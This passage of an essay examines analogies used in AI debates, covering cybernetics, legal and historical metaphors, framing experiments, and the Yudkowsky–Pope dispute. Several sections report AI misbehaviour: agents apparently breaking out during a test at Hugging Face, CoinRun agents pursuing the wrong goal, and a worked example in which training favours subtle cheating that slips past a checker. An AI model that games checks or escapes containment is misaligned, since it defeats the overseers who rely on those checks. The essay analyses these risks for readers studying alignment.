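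In 2021 Shalizi thought he had been a little harsh. He decided he had been too optimistic in assuming that people everywhere had already absorbed ideas such as the need for a working feedback channel. The 2018 Lion Air crash is a good example of what he had overlooked, because one crew had not reported a fault to the next.

Shalizi also wrote that the burden of proof was on anyone who still hoped for a general science of communication and control. Wang and colleagues try to meet that burden in a 2026 paper whose title plays on Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. They call cybernetics the "missing science" of AI agents and say that engineers have so far built agents by trial and error.

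One of their six laws concerns channel capacity, the most information a channel can carry in a given time. Suppose an agent makes 12 mistakes an hour, and each needs one of 1,024 equally likely corrections. Specifying each correction takes 10 bits, so the agent needs 120 bits of correction an hour. A supervisor who can press "approve" or "reject" once a minute supplies at most 60. The supervisor could exceed that limit by typing a sentence instead, but not by choosing more carefully between the two buttons.

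This calculation gives builders a limit before they test anything, which is what Shalizi's challenge requires. It works only if somebody can count the possible corrections, which nobody can do for most real tasks. Engineers already do much of the rest of what Wang and colleagues advise, such as returning tool results to the model in a structured form.

### Do comparisons change opinion or policy?

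In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a tool, a slave, an alien and a nuclear weapon. He argues that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That standard is too lenient for analogies used to make predictions. If someone argues that an operator can always stop an AI agent because an operator can always stop a lathe, the conclusion may be false.

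Maas's best evidence that comparisons have practical effects comes from law, because courts often have to fit a new thing into an old category. In the United States, a company that runs a search engine has some legal protection when its results lead to false statements. A chatbot's maker may share that protection if a court treats the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but may be liable for what the chatbot produces if the court treats it as a producer of content.

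Maas's historical cases are harder to interpret. The American military called the internet "cyberspace" and treated it as another domain of war, like land or sea. Maas says this helped bring about US Cyber Command, but the military might have set up such a command whatever it called the internet. In the early 1950s, an official Soviet campaign attacked cybernetics as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Soviet philosophers rejected the analogy between people and machines, and the Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. But the campaign was anti-American and also targeted genetics and linguistics, so politics may explain more of the delay than the rejection of the analogy does.

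On public opinion, Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime in a city. Those who read that crime was a "beast" leaned more towards policing and punishment, while those who read that it was a "virus" put more weight on measures like those used in public health. Most people in both groups still preferred policing and punishment.

Later work has mostly recorded which comparisons people make. *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025) describes several schemes for classifying them, including one with eight kinds of human-like wording. *From tools to thieves* (2025) quotes members of the public who compared AI with a toddler, a fairy godmother and the push-button homes people imagined in the 1950s.

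According to NEPC's *AI … Minding Our Language*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in *Science* in 2024 that comparing AI with a mind makes people readier to give it human roles, such as counselling. The argument is plausible, but the examples in NEPC's account do not show how much of this is due to the comparison and how much is due to chatbots being cheap and fluent.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether human-like wording changed how 815 Americans saw AI. Most read articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got human-like wording, such as how models "think", and the rest got the same content in plainer terms. All participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. On 12 of the 13 measures, the results favoured little or no difference between the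 wordings, and the remaining measure was inconclusive.

A separate group of 97 read articles about catastrophic dangers. Hou and colleagues assessed the changes in their views with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. Belief that AI is good for society fell, with a factor of about 147,000 in favour of an effect. Confidence in safety testing also fell, with a factor of about 37. The second result is less secure, because the questions about testing differed between the two surveys and always came in the same order. Somewhat surprisingly, the experiment was inconclusive on whether the articles made people more worried about losing control of AI.

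The experiment used a single reading session, so it could not measure the effect of years of exposure. It also tested different wordings rather than comparisons to different machines. To learn whether comparisons to older machines persuade readers, researchers could give two groups the same facts about an AI agent, comparing it to an autopilot for one group and to a reactor for the other.

### Rockets and computer security

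Yudkowsky often compares alignment with rocketry. On a podcast in 2023, he argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. He granted that he must be wrong about something but did not expect his mistake to make the problem easier. People building their first rocket usually make mistakes, he said, but it would be strange if a mistake sent the rocket twice as high on half the fuel.

This overlooks a common kind of mistake. Someone may be too pessimistic and predict that the heat of re-entry will destroy a spacecraft, because they haven't thought of heat-resistant tiles.

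Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5 per cent, argued more broadly in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that people should distrust lessons from rocketry because machine learning is so unlike other fields. Engineers can often improve a model by doubling its size without other adjustments, whereas a rocket with a fuel tank twice the size may explode.

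Researchers can add together what two copies of a model have learned, which nobody could do with two rockets. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.0. Training one copy to translate moves it to 1.3, and training another to summarise moves it to 0.8. Adding both changes, +0.3 and −0.2, to the original value gives 1.1. Doing the same for every parameter can produce a model that is good at both tasks.

Pope's examples show that models tolerate changes that would wreck a rocket. But his examples concern skill, and Yudkowsky worries about goals. When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, for example, the agents still played skilfully but ran past it.

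Pope also criticized the "security mindset", the habit of assuming that a clever opponent will look for any flaw. If a filter stops 99 out of 100 harmful requests, an attacker can find the one that works and keep sending it, so the filter soon gives no protection. Pope argued that training has no such attacker, because gradient descent does not adapt to defeat developers' methods.

A commenter on Pope's essay replied that the difference between ordinary software and computer security is whether the system is "thinking back". Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would think back and that the security mindset would then be appropriate, but he denied that the training process itself is an adversary. The commenter accepted this, and the two then disagreed only about how often training would produce a system that works against its developers.

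The break-in at Hugging Face supports the commenter's view on containment, because it happened without an outside attacker. It is weaker evidence against Pope's view of training, because the agents were apparently trying to pass a test rather than protect their goals from change.

Training can also defeat a check without any opponent. Suppose a model gains 1 point for cheating that goes unnoticed and loses 1 point when a checker catches it. If the checker catches 90 per cent of crude cheating but only 10 per cent of subtle cheating, the average results are:

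crude: 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8

subtle: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = +0.8

Training will discourage the crude kind and encourage the subtle kind, so asking how a check could fail is useful even when nothing is trying to beat it.

Yudkowsky replied briefly to Pope, calling the essay "kinda long" and asking for its strongest point. He later said that critics should answer his written list of arguments, "A List of Lethalities", rather than an unscripted podcast for beginners. This is a reasonable defence of the rocket remark, but he had also defended the security mindset in writing, so Pope's objection to that deserved a fuller answer.

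### Suggesting, explaining and proving

An analogy can suggest ideas worth checking even if it is too weak to prove anything. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that nuclear comparisons are especially common in proposals about global catastrophe, and that critics often consider the two technologies too different. It also credits the analogy with making ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. Someone familiar with nuclear treaties might ask whether inspectors could count AI chips as they account for uranium, which would be worth investigating even if the answer turned out to be no.

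Using a comparison to explain AI requires more care, because the audience may not know where the comparison stops holding. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) defends metaphors that scientists treat as provisional and keep within one field. Brain and AI researchers, for example, both use the word "reward" and can keep its two meanings separate. A newcomer may conclude that a model enjoys its reward, which in training is only a number. For this reason, *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) expresses suspicion of articles that tell the public AI is "just like" something familiar.

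Proof by analogy needs a shared cause, as Hesse required, or at least a clear reason why the likeness matters. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008, when he mocked people who expected a neural network to become intelligent because it was as complicated and interconnected as a brain. Commenters on Pope's essay disagreed about whether Yudkowsky was also predicting that such networks would fail. If he was, he was wrong, but the argument he attacked was still bad, because a network with the wrong training can be just as interconnected and learn nothing useful.

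Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of ignoring this standard in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three have a stake in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, a company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world. They object that the book's chapter on misalignment relies on a dialogue between aliens and a story about an invented company, and includes almost no research on real models.

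Barnett and colleagues mainly criticise the comparison of training with evolution in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people came to like ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce similarly unpredictable desires. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only genes, which contain nothing a person learns in life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the model directly. This difference is relevant because it concerns how each process shapes behaviour.

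Their own analogy is that someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, and they conclude that "You do get what you train for." The CoinRun agents are a counterexample, because they learned the wrong goal despite direct adjustment and a correct reward.
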